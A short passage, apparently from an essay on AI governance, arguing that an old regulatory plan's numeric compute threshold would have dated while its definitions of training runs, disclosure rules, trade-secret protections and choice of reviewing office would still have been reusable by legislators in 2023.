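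This is the strongest example of a plan becoming outdated, but only the number would have needed updating. The drafters would also have had to define a training run, decide what companies must disclose, protect trade secrets and choose an office to read the reports. Legislators in 2023 could have reused that work even if their predecessors had ignored it.
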